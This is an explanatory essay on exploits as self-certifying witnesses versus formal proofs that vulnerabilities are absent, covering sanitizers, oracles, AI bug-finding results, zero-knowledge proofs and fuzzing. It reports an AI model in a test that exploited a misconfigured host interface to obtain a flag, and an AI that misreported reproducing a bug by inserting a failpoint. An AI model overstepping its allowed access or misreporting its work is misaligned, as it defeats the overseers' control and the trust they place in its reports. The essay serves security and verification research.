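# Exploits as Self-Certifying Witnesses and Proofs That Vulnerabilities Are Absent

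## The two claims and how each is checked

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets some input make a program break a security rule. An attacker needs only one such input, while a defender who wants to be certain needs to know that none exists among all the inputs the program could receive. Programmers have understood this difference since at least the 1960s. It matters for AI because AI systems now write both attacks on software and mathematical proofs about software, and a computer can check either one, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

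### Programs, inputs and rules

A program P takes an input x, which may be a file, a network packet or a series of messages. A security rule R forbids some outcome for every input. For example, the program must never write outside the memory it has reserved, or must never release a secret to someone without the password. Such rules are part of the program's specification, the formal statement of what it must or must not do.

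In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien points out that defining a flaw requires some idea of what the flawless program would have been. Dullien's working example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and gives a secret to whoever supplies its password. Passwords are 32 bits long, so the rule is that an attacker who gets k turns at the machine may have at most a k in 2³² chance of obtaining someone else's secret, the same chance as blind guessing. A garbled error message would be a bug but not a vulnerability, because it would not break this rule.

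An exploit is an input, or series of inputs, that uses a vulnerability to achieve something the attacker wants, such as taking over the machine. A proof of concept only has to show that the vulnerability is real, even if it gains the attacker nothing. The mechanism that decides whether a run broke the rule is usually called an oracle, and the choice of oracle depends on the rule. For memory errors, it is commonly a sanitizer, a tool that programmers build into a test version of the program to report out-of-bounds accesses.

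With X for the range of inputs at issue, the two claims look like this:

| | Existential claim | Universal claim |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Some input x makes program P break rule R | No input x makes program P break rule R |
| In symbols | ∃x ∈ X: P(x) breaks R | ∀x ∈ X: P(x) does not break R |
| What establishes it | One such input | An argument that covers all of X |
| How to check it | Run P on the input and consult the oracle | Give the argument, as a formal proof, to a proof checker |

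Exactly one of them is true, provided that x includes everything that can vary from one run to the next.

An input that establishes the existential claim is a witness. A formal proof is an argument written in a language strict enough for a program, the proof checker, to check each step. Both are certificates, which let a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that led to it. Checking can take much less work than searching. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, the agents worked for almost two weeks and produced about six billion tokens (fragments of words). The proof checker Lean had to check only the finished proof, and a second program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the standard one.

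A description of a vulnerability is not yet a witness. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a system for producing and confirming web exploits, treats every reported finding as a hypothesis until a run confirms it. The paper cites the case of curl, a widely used file-transfer library that paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. According to the paper, about 20% of the submissions curl received were mistaken AI-generated reports that were fluent and plausible but contained nothing to run.

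### A parser with four bad lengths

An invented example shows how different the two claims can be, and how similar. A parser, a program that reads structured data, receives a message that begins with a 16-bit number n, from 0 to 65,535, giving the number of bytes that follow. The parser needs n + 4 bytes of memory, n for those bytes and four for a label it will add later. But it does the addition in 16 bits, where numbers wrap round to zero after 65,535, so it reserves only (n + 4) mod 65,536 bytes. It then copies the n bytes in. The rule R is that the parser must never write past the end of the reserved memory.

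This works for all but four lengths. A message of 100 bytes, for example, gets 104 bytes of space. But at n = 65,532 the sum is 65,536, which wraps to 0, so the parser copies 65,532 bytes into a space of 0 bytes. Lengths of 65,533, 65,534 and 65,535 also cause an overflow, because they get only one, two and three bytes.

Anyone who receives a message with n = 65,535 can run the parser on it once under a sanitizer and see the overflow. An exploit is self-certifying in the sense that this check does not depend on who found the message, how they found it, or whether they are honest.

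Coming across the flaw by chance is another matter. Fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures, in its crudest form picks lengths at random. Each random length then has a chance of 4 in 65,536, or 1 in 16,384, of being a bad one. The chance that 10,000 of them all miss is

(1 − 1/16,384)^10,000 ≈ 0.54.

So a tester who runs 10,000 random tests on this broken parser will see nothing wrong about 54% of the time. After 10,000 random tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on random inputs is below about 3 in 10,000, which is true of this parser. But that bound doesn't help against an attacker, who will send a length of 65,535 every time instead of choosing lengths at random.

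Now suppose the programmer adds a check, so that the parser rejects any message unless n ≤ 65,531. Two lines show that the repaired parser obeys R on every input:

1. If n ≤ 65,531, then n + 4 ≤ 65,535, so the sum does not wrap and the parser reserves n + 4 bytes.
2. Since n ≤ n + 4, the n bytes fit.

The parser copies nothing for larger n. The argument covers all lengths at once, and it would not need to be longer if lengths had 64 bits and the check used a correspondingly larger number.

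A hurried programmer might have rejected only 65,535, the length in the bug report. The reported message would then stop working, so rerunning it would suggest that the fix had succeeded, but three other bad lengths would remain. Ten thousand random tests would miss all three about 63% of the time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) makes the general point that describing an update as a repair does not establish that the vulnerability is gone.

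*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw much like the parser's. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of 16-bit entries recording which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The value 65,535 stands for "no slice". Real video has a handful of slices per frame, but a frame built with 65,536 contains one numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty entry for a neighbouring block and writes out of bounds. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026.

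### Dijkstra's remark

People who discuss the limits of testing usually quote the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." The notes first circulated in August 1969, and the same sentence appears in his working paper *Structured programming*, from the same month.

Dijkstra's remark closes an argument about a circuit. His university had a computer that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs to check the multiplier, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, but all of them have to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness can't treat the mechanism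 as a black box and has to use its internal structure, which for a program means its text.

Taken literally, the remark is false. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by testing all of them. The parser has only 65,536 lengths, which a computer can test quickly. Testing each length once is also better than picking lengths at random, since 65,536 random tests would still have about a 2% chance of missing all four bad lengths.

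However, one test per message length is enough only because a message's contents don't affect how much memory the parser reserves or how much it copies. The tester learns this by reading the code, since each length allows far too many possible contents to try. So even this exhaustive test relies on an argument from the program's text, which supports Dijkstra's point. With 64-bit lengths, testing every length would take over 580,000 years at a million tests a second.

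### Why the question arises for AI

If an AI system is very capable but nobody has good grounds for trusting it, one way to get useful work out of it is to accept only what a machine can check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, recommend proofs for this reason. A proof may be very hard to find, but a checker can validate it whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes a similar point, that flattery has no effect on a proof checker. One existing checker for general mathematics is only 300 lines of Python.

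*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general design on this idea. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Nothing the AI produces takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

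One of their proposed applications is to have AI rewrite existing software in a form proved free of vulnerabilities. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since moved in that direction. In a revised thesis of May 2026, its director, Nora Ammann, judged that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first field of application. The programme is now spending £22m on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

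Exploits can be checked too. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because these are "particularly easy to verify". When they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, every one turned out to be real. That model had turned its Firefox findings into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment. A rule of accepting only checkable work from an AI would let those exploits through as readily as a proof that the browser was safe. Whether the rule makes anyone safer depends on whether easy checking does more to encourage exploits or proofs of safety.

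### The argument that cheap checking favours attackers

The plainest case for pessimism comes from Saghir, in *The verification asymmetry*, an essay of April 2026. Offence asks whether a vulnerability exists, and a single example answers that. Defence asks whether every threat has been caught, and no number of examples can answer that. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has the older slogan behind it, that an attacker needs one edge case which the defenders failed to model, while defenders must secure every path the program can take. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

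1. Anyone can check an exploit by running it.
2. Security is a universal claim: no input breaks the rule.
3. Only a proof establishes a universal claim.
4. Proofs are harder to get than exploits.
5. So cheap checking helps attackers more than defenders.

All five are open to question, and the following sections test each one. The parser example suggests some of the problems. Running the exploit was enough to confirm the parser's overflow because a sanitizer can detect one, but not every rule has an oracle that good. The universal claim covered only one rule and one program, whereas a defender has to consider many of both and may in practice accept less than certainty.

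Premise 3 has a good deal of support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, because it removes whole classes of vulnerabilities, whereas patching removes them one at a time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts proofs about every possible input with testing and code review, which it calls fundamentally limited. Saghir's essay at one point goes further and says "nobody can check" the defender's claim. This is too strong, because the two-line argument above is a check of such a claim. Elsewhere, Saghir allows for formal proof but doubts that it scales.

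That doubt is premise 4, and much of the argument depends on it. For the toy parser, the proof was no harder to find than the exploit, but that is poor evidence about an operating system. Past experience doesn't settle what AI will make possible either, since *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent wrote 7,800 lines of machine-checked proof in four days.

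Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. A finished proof is also easy to check, so an AI that gets better at exploits by having failed ones rejected quickly could get better at proofs in the same way. The inference also assumes that exploits serve attackers and proofs serve defenders, but defenders use exploits too, as Saghir grants, to find what they need to repair before somebody else does. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which had AI agents attack and defend the same machines under the same conditions, concludes that an advantage for the attacker is not inevitable.

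## What a working exploit proves

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that anyone can check an exploit by running it. This is true for the parser. Whether it is true in general depends on what a successful run establishes, and working that out requires a more careful definition of an exploit than "an input that works".

### Dullien's definition

Dullien begins with the machine that the programmer meant to build, the intended finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. A state of the password server, for instance, is the list of password-secret pairs it currently holds. No such machine exists in hardware, so the programmer writes a program that imitates it on an ordinary processor, whose memory can take on vastly more states than the design needs. Dullien sorts the processor's possible states into sets that do not overlap:

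Q(processor) = Q(sane) ∪ Q(transitory) ∪ Q(weird).

A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs while the program moves from one sane state to another, as when the server has stored a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. Any other state is a weird state, which corresponds to nothing in the design. When the parser has reserved three bytes and writes a fourth, it enters a weird state, because the intended parser never holds a message larger than the space reserved for it.

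The program does not necessarily stop there. It may go on applying its ordinary code, written for sane states, to a weird one, and each new input causes another transition. Whoever sends the inputs is then programming a device that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. Exploitation consists of choosing a sane state to start from, entering a weird state, and sending inputs until a security rule breaks. Dullien demonstrates this on a version of the password server that keeps its pairs in linked lists. If an attacker may change one bit of its memory, the server can end up printing another user's secret. (A version that uses a plain table provably withstands the same attacker.)

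By this definition, a vulnerability is a way into a weird state, and one vulnerability probably has infinitely many exploits. A crash may show that the program got into a weird state without showing that an attacker can do anything useful from there.

The definition leaves out flaws in the intended design. Dullien's security rules are by construction true of the intended machine, so a design that lets any stranger reset any password contains no weird state. The earlier, looser definition of an exploit also covers that case.

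### Input, environment and oracle

An input proves nothing until somebody runs it somewhere and decides what counts as success. A witness that other people can check therefore has three parts: the input x, an environment E and an oracle O. The environment is everything else that affects the run, such as the version of the program, its settings, the data already in memory and the timing of events. A successful check establishes one fact:

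O accepts the run of P on x in E.

To conclude from this fact that real systems are vulnerable, one must also assume that the oracle O accepts only runs that break the rule R, and that the environment E resembles the real systems in whatever made the exploit work. Running the exploit again supports neither assumption. A failed run shows even less, since the oracle may have failed to detect the breach or the environment may have been wrong.

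The person checking also has to control everything except x. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, from the database company Materialize, describes an AI that claimed to have reproduced a bug after adding a failpoint, an artificial fault, to the code. The failpoint completely changed the path the program took, so the failure was real but occurred in a different program. If whoever reports a bug may also edit the program, the settings or the test, a successful run is very little evidence that the original program has the bug. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, from the security firm zkSecurity, warns that even a proof of concept written by an AI can be slop.

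### A sanitizer, a flag and a balance

The best-known memory sanitizer is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues presented in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). It keeps a record of which addresses the program may use, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. When the program reserves a block, the sanitizer leaves forbidden strips called redzones on either side. On the heap, the memory that programs reserve as they run, redzones are between 16 and 2,048 bytes wide, according to *Tech-ASan* (2025). When the program releases a block, the sanitizer marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse. The compiler inserts a check before every read and write, and an access to a forbidden address produces an error report.

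This catches the parser's overflow because the copy runs off the end of the block into the redzone. But if a flaw let an attacker write a single byte 5,000 bytes past the end of a block, the write would skip over the redzone, and the sanitizer would not detect it if it landed inside another block in use. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, describes both this gap and the lack of redzones between the parts of a single object, which lets an overflow from one part into the next go unreported. AddressSanitizer also does not check for reads of memory that the program never filled in, as *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) points out. *LiteRSan* (2025) describes a further problem, which is that once the program reuses a freed block, the sanitizer marks it as valid again and can no longer detect that an old reference to it is invalid.

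False alarms are rarer but do occur. The documentation from LLVM, the compiler project that includes AddressSanitizer, warns that the tool's check for overflows inside containers such as resizable lists is prone to them. Carlini and colleagues' claim that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations" fits their own results but is therefore a little too strong in general.

A correct report can also understate the problem. In November 2024, a fuzzer found an out-of-bounds access in the part of Linux that filters network traffic. The kernel's sanitizer reports the first bad access, which was a read, so the flaw was recorded as a read. Carlini and colleagues explain that the kernel then used the same faulty position for a write, which is far more useful to an attacker.

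In a secret-flag test, the organiser puts a random string, the flag, in a file that only an administrator should be able to read, and the attacker succeeds by returning the string. The oracle only has to compare two strings. If the flag has 128 random bits, a guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. The check doesn't require knowing what went wrong, so it works for memory errors, stolen passwords and bad designs. But it misses any attack that crashes the server or alters its records without reading the file.

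The oracle also accepts the flag however the attacker got it. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives the standard example. A target machine failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model being tested found a management interface on the host computer that had been left open by mistake, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had the copy print the flag. The flag and the security failure were both real, but the failure was in the test equipment, which the oracle could not detect from the flag.

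For smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, the tester can use an account balance. The tester copies the state of the blockchain at some moment into a private simulator, gives the attacker's account a starting sum, runs the proposed transactions and looks at the balance again. With t as the smallest gain that counts, the oracle accepts if

balance after − balance before ≥ t.

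This test comes close to measuring what a thief wants, but it misses attacks that freeze or destroy other people's money without enriching the attacker, and attacks that pay into an account or currency the tester did not think to watch. It also passes an honest trader who buys a token on one exchange and sells it for more on another. Raising t excludes small trades but not large ones, because theft breaks a rule about who is entitled to the money, and a balance doesn't record that. zkSecurity mentions a 2026 case in which researchers exploited a live system to rescue roughly $1.5 million, and a thief's balance would have risen in the same way.

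### How often the reports are right

*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, an essay from the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, argues for running every proof of concept an AI produces, because if the reported vulnerability does not exist, the proof of concept will not trigger anything and only energy is wasted.

All 112 reported Firefox bugs were real, which supports this, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.6% at 95% confidence.

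Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. Of the rest, they judged 165 to be invalid and 493 to be real but less severe than the model had rated them.

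The difference is too large to be luck. If the Firefox reports had been wrong as often as those in the wider scan, the chance of all 112 being correct would have been about 1 in 65,000. The most likely reason is the oracle. A sanitizer can confirm memory errors in a browser, but the wider scan also found flaws that sanitizers don't detect. One, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, making a fake site look legitimate. This explanation remains an inference, because Anthropic does not break down the 165 failures by type, and the model and the software also differed.

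The 62.4% figure concerns severity, which no sanitizer measures. Severity depends on who can reach the flaw, what they gain and how many systems it affects. In April, contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because all 1,752 reports in the later sample started with a high or critical rating, so a reassessment could only confirm that rating or count against it.

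Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raised a different objection, that the April figure left out how often the model flags sound code. Researchers who examined similar models found that those that catch nearly every real bug also describe plausible vulnerabilities in code that has already been fixed. The 90.6% only partly answers this objection, because it covers reports that the model itself had rated as severe, and in the April setup a final AI agent had already filtered out unreal or trivial reports. The error rate of the raw output is still unknown.

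The human part of the work is also substantial. For each finding, Anthropic or an outside firm first runs the exploit to reproduce the problem, then reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report.

### Logic bugs

A logic bug makes a program break a rule about how it should work, even though each individual operation looks normal. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a login function, which should admit only authorised users. If it can be bypassed, the program admits an unauthorised user without accessing any forbidden memory address. The researchers concede that for such bugs they lose the near-perfect validation that sanitizers gave them.

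One remedy is to write down the missing rule and use it as an oracle. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that infers properties a piece of code should have and tests them on generated inputs. A sorting function, for example, should return the same items it received. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. But the researchers had to validate its findings extensively by hand, because a failed test means that either the program or the inferred property is wrong, without showing which.

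Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) measures how much finding logic bugs depends on knowing the rule. Pogorelec (2026) describes the setup in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already repaired, including nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression programs (three in zstd and one in Brotli). They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They ran each method three times on each bug. An input counted as a success if the repaired and unrepaired versions gave different results for it.

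The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and checks suspected bugs by testing. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show that the code always obeys its rules, and treats any step it cannot justify as a possible bug. The third method was fuzzing with the model's help. The fourth, symbolic execution, traces the program using algebraic unknowns instead of actual values and calculates which inputs lead down each path. In half the trials, the researchers told the model which rule the bug broke.

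| Method | Bugs found from code alone (of 21) | Bugs found when told the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found even the 13 bugs counted under symbolic execution by reading the source code, and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

The proof method found 8 bugs without the rule and 21 with it, so for most of these bugs, working out what the program was supposed to do was harder than finding an input that broke the rule. Attempting a proof also worked surprisingly well for finding counterexamples. If a universal claim is false, some input violates it, and the step where the proof fails is a good place to look for that input.

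The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule, although a model with 1,000 attempts might find one by accident. Fuzzing had no successes, so such accidents probably matter little. The sample is also small, at 21 bugs, and Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs. This may explain part of the improvement in code review without hints, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

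More important for the premise, the oracle in this experiment was the repaired program. It is an excellent oracle, but it exists only after somebody has found and fixed the bug. The trials also turned up 316 other bugs, for which the experiment had no repaired program to use as an oracle. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

The same study also looked for new bugs in current software, and one of its discoveries shows that a logic bug can have a good oracle when the rule is explicit. In the programming language Rust, code written in the safe subset is supposed never to use memory after freeing it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Claude wrote a five-line program that the compiler accepts as safe but that reads freed memory. Anyone can confirm this by running the program in Miri,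 a tool that detects such errors. Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, still had Rust developers look at the example before filing it, and held back further candidates that had not yet been checked.

Some rules cannot be checked by running anything. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Zhou, 2026) considers mistakes in written arguments that a cryptographic scheme is secure. To judge whether a reported mistake is real, someone has to reason about the argument's assumptions and probability bounds. The paper's auditing system relies on a collection of known flaws and a grading guide, which experts revise when it does not cover a case.

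### Exploits that succeed only sometimes

One of the new flaws reported in Anthropic's study let any local macOS user take over the whole machine. Apple attributed it to a race condition, an error that occurs only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order. With a race condition, the same input may fail hundreds of times and then succeed.

Suppose an exploit works in 1 run out of 1,000. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly reject it. They would need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05. One success is still enough to prove that the vulnerability exists, and the low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can retry freely. But each run is another chance for an unreliable oracle to raise a false alarm, so an exploit that rarely succeeds needs a more reliable oracle.

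SQLite had a bug of this kind from 2010 onwards. Antithesis, a software-testing company, quotes the developers as saying they could never reproduce it in normal operation. To test their fix, the developers added code to SQLite that forces the unlucky timing. This code resembles the failpoint that Materialize's engineer rejected, but it is legitimate because the order of events it forces could also occur without it. In terms of the definitions, the timing has moved from the environment into the input. Recording the exact order of events and replaying it on a system that can follow it makes an occasional success dependable.

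### Leaks that need two runs

Suppose a server answers a request with 16 bytes that look like random filler but may be part of somebody's secret. A tester cannot tell which from this run alone. The tester can store a different secret, keep everything else the same and send the request again. If the answer changes, it depends on the secret.

The rule here is that for every input x and every two secrets s and s′,

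what the attacker sees of P(x, s) = what the attacker sees of P(x, s′).

A witness against the rule that a program must not leak secrets consists of an input and two secrets, and the oracle compares the two runs. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named rules about sets of runs "hyperproperties". Sanitizers still catch some leaks, those in which the program reads past the end of a block of memory. Carlini and colleagues found a leak in Linux that involves no bad access. Linux loads its kernel at a random place in memory so that attackers will not know where anything is, but the kernel was deliberately giving ordinary programs an address that revealed its location. Nothing in a single run looks forbidden, but comparing two runs with the kernel in different places would expose the leak.

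The condition "everything else exactly the same" is hard to meet. If the server uses random numbers, its answers will differ between runs even when nothing leaks, so the tester has to fix the random numbers or compare averages over many runs. The attacker may also be able to see how long an answer takes. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that small differences in running time can reveal private keys.

The rule is also too strict for many programs. Dullien's password server has to behave differently when someone supplies the right password, so an attacker learns whether a guess was correct. Dullien's rule therefore limits the attacker's chance of success to k in 2³² after k turns. No single run can break such a rule, because an attacker who obtains a secret on the first turn may have guessed the password. Two successes in two single-turn attempts, each against a fresh random password, would be much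 harder to attribute to luck, since the chance of guessing both passwords is 1 in 2⁶⁴. So for this server, even a stolen secret is only statistical evidence of a vulnerability, although repeated successes quickly make the evidence overwhelming.

### Crashes that yield no attack

Anyone with the right video file can confirm the FFmpeg flaw with a sanitizer. But the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues expect that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The file therefore proves that FFmpeg writes out of bounds, but not that the sender of a video can take over the computer that plays it. Many inputs that crash a program don't reveal serious vulnerabilities, so in earlier work Anthropic had Claude critique and re-rank the crashes it found.

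A crash can be the whole attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that lets a remote attacker crash the machine repeatedly. If the rule is that the machine must stay available, the crash violates that rule and no further exploit is necessary.

Failing to build an attack from a crash does not show that no attack exists. The statement "this flaw is not exploitable" is a universal claim about every program an attacker could write for the weird machine. Dullien lists several memory errors that large parts of the security community wrongly believed could not help an attacker, including a bug in the Apache web server and random bit flips in faulty hardware. Mythos Preview found numerous out-of-bounds writes in Linux, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but failed to exploit any of these remotely after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues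 reasonably attribute this to Linux's layers of defence, but the failure is evidence only about one model's efforts.

A working exploit can also show that a bug that looks harmless is exploitable. Mythos Preview found an overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked harmless on a first reading of the source code because compilers commonly place a guard value next to such a buffer to detect overflows. Here the compiler had left the guard out, which Carlini and colleagues write that they noticed only by attempting the exploit.

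### Test copies and live targets

An exploit that works in a test may still fail against the system it is meant for. The sanitizer changes the program. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* reports that the program takes 1.5 to 3 times the processor time with the sanitizer and a similar multiple of the memory, which is one reason developers use sanitizers mainly for testing. The redzones and the delayed reuse of freed memory also move data around, so an exploit that depends on where data lies can work in the ordinary version and not in the test version, or the reverse.

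What an exploit proves also depends on where it runs. Two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues published in detail need permission to administer the network, which ordinary users lack on most well-protected machines. On a machine that grants it, the exploit demonstrably gives full control. On the others it proves nothing, although the faulty code may be identical. Testing an exploit on a simulated blockchain has a similar weakness, because prices and balances on the real one have changed since the tester made the copy.

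The remedy is to test in an environment as close to the target as possible. Carlini and colleagues state that they ran the exploits in their report with all defences switched on. An attacker has the advantage of being able to test on the real target. A defender who owns the system can do the same, but few would risk crashing a server that customers are using, and an outside researcher usually doesn't have permission.

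### Proving an exploit exists without revealing it

Anyone who is given an exploit to check can also use it to attack. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unrepaired. They published cryptographic hashes of some of their exploits and reports, which are short fingerprints from which nobody can recover the text. Once they release a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that it existed when the hash was published. Until then, nobody else can tell whether the exploit in it works.

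A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the prover knows an input x for which O accepts the run of P on x in E. The program, environment and oracle are public, and only x is secret. The prover runs the exploit in private, records every step of the processor, and locks the record with cryptography that hides the values but prevents any later change to them. The verifier then tests the locked record to confirm that each step follows from the one before it and that the oracle accepts the last state. Someone without a working exploit would have only a negligible chance of passing.

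David Heath, Yibin Yang, David Devecsery and Vladimir Kolesnikov built such a system for C programs, described in *Zero Knowledge for Everything and Everyone* (2021). They used it to prove that versions of two standard Linux tools, sed and gzip, each had a bug. Their simulated processor ran at up to 11,000 cycles a second over a fast local network. At that speed, a million cycles take about a minute and a half, and one second of work on a three-gigahertz processor would take about three days.

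A later system, *Cheesecloth* (2023), by Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues, reduces the work by processing the public parts of a run in advance and revealing some information about which parts of the program ran. It proves the existence of a memory error in an old version of FFmpeg and of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private data from the memory of web servers. To express the Heartbleed leak, the system labels stored data and tracks where the secret goes, so it does not need to compare two runs.

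A company that receives such a proof cannot dismiss the report as invented, but it cannot fix the flaw from the proof alone, so the researcher must still disclose the details privately. The proof also depends on the public descriptions of E and O as much as an ordinary test does. If the description of E leaves out a defence that every real machine has, the proof can be valid even though the exploit doesn't work on any real machine.

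## Ways to establish that no bad input exists

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument was that security is a universal claim, and premise 3 was that only a proof can establish such a claim. Premise 2 must be more precise before anyone can test premise 3. "This program is secure" is too vague to prove until someone specifies what must never happen, on which inputs, and what the attacker can do besides sending inputs.

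### Three scopes for one parser

Let A be the set of things an attacker can do to the machine beyond sending it inputs. The full claim is then

∀x ∈ X, ∀a ∈ A: P(x, a) obeys R.

The toy parser shows how much depends on X, R and A.

| What varies | The claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs X | The unrepaired parser never writes out of bounds on messages of up to 1,500 bytes | Yes. The sum wraps only from 65,532 upwards |
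| Rule R | The repaired parser, if it keeps every message it accepts, never uses more than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) of memory | No. 16,385 messages of the largest permitted size exceed it |
| Attacker's powers A | The repaired parser never writes out of bounds, even if the attacker can flip one bit of its memory | No. For n = 100 it reserves 104 bytes, and flipping the top bit of n before the copy makes it copy 32,868 |

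The broken parser is safe only while it sits behind network equipment that discards long messages. The two-line proof for the repaired parser is correct, but it covers only one rule and assumes that an attacker can only send messages.

People who make security claims often don't say what kind of attacker they assume. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, a 2026 audit of schemes that derive secret keys from biological data, examined 24 security claims from 12 studies and found none fully supported. One recurring reason was the lack of any attacker model. Even when a claim includes a model, attackers may ignore it. When the American standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, the designers of a candidate called DFC offered a proof that it resisted certain attacks. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then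 applied attacks from outside the proof's model to weakened versions of DFC.

The choice of rule matters just as much. A list on Ecosyste.ms of bugs that fuzzers found in Rust programs does not count crashes or exhausted memory as security issues, but someone running an emergency telephone line would count both.

Some researchers conclude that universal claims about security are hopeless. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure, much as Dijkstra argued about bugs. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, adds that defenders often learn only afterwards which rules they needed. For example, processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. This seemed harmless until researchers found that the resulting timing differences can reveal secrets.

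Böhme is right that nobody can prove a list of rules complete, but that doesn't prevent anyone from proving the rules already on it. For example, there is a definite answer to whether any message makes the parser write out of bounds. Premise 2 is therefore true of each rule separately, once someone has fixed its scope. Without a scope, "secure" is too vague to be a universal claim.

### Fuzzing and the chance of an unseen failure

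Fuzzing gives the weakest support for the claim that no bad input exists. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

Statistics can do better than this, as Böhme showed in *STADS* (2018) with a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught n insects may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, the inputs are the insects, and the species are the paths that inputs take through the program, with a crash counting as a species of its own. If f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, then

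chance that the next input does something new ≈ f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented while breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If the tester draws all n inputs independently from the same distribution, every order of those inputs is equally likely. The last input showed something new only if no other input took its path. A fraction f₁/n of the inputs took a path that no other input took, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the last input showed something new. The chance for the next input is about the same or slightly lower.

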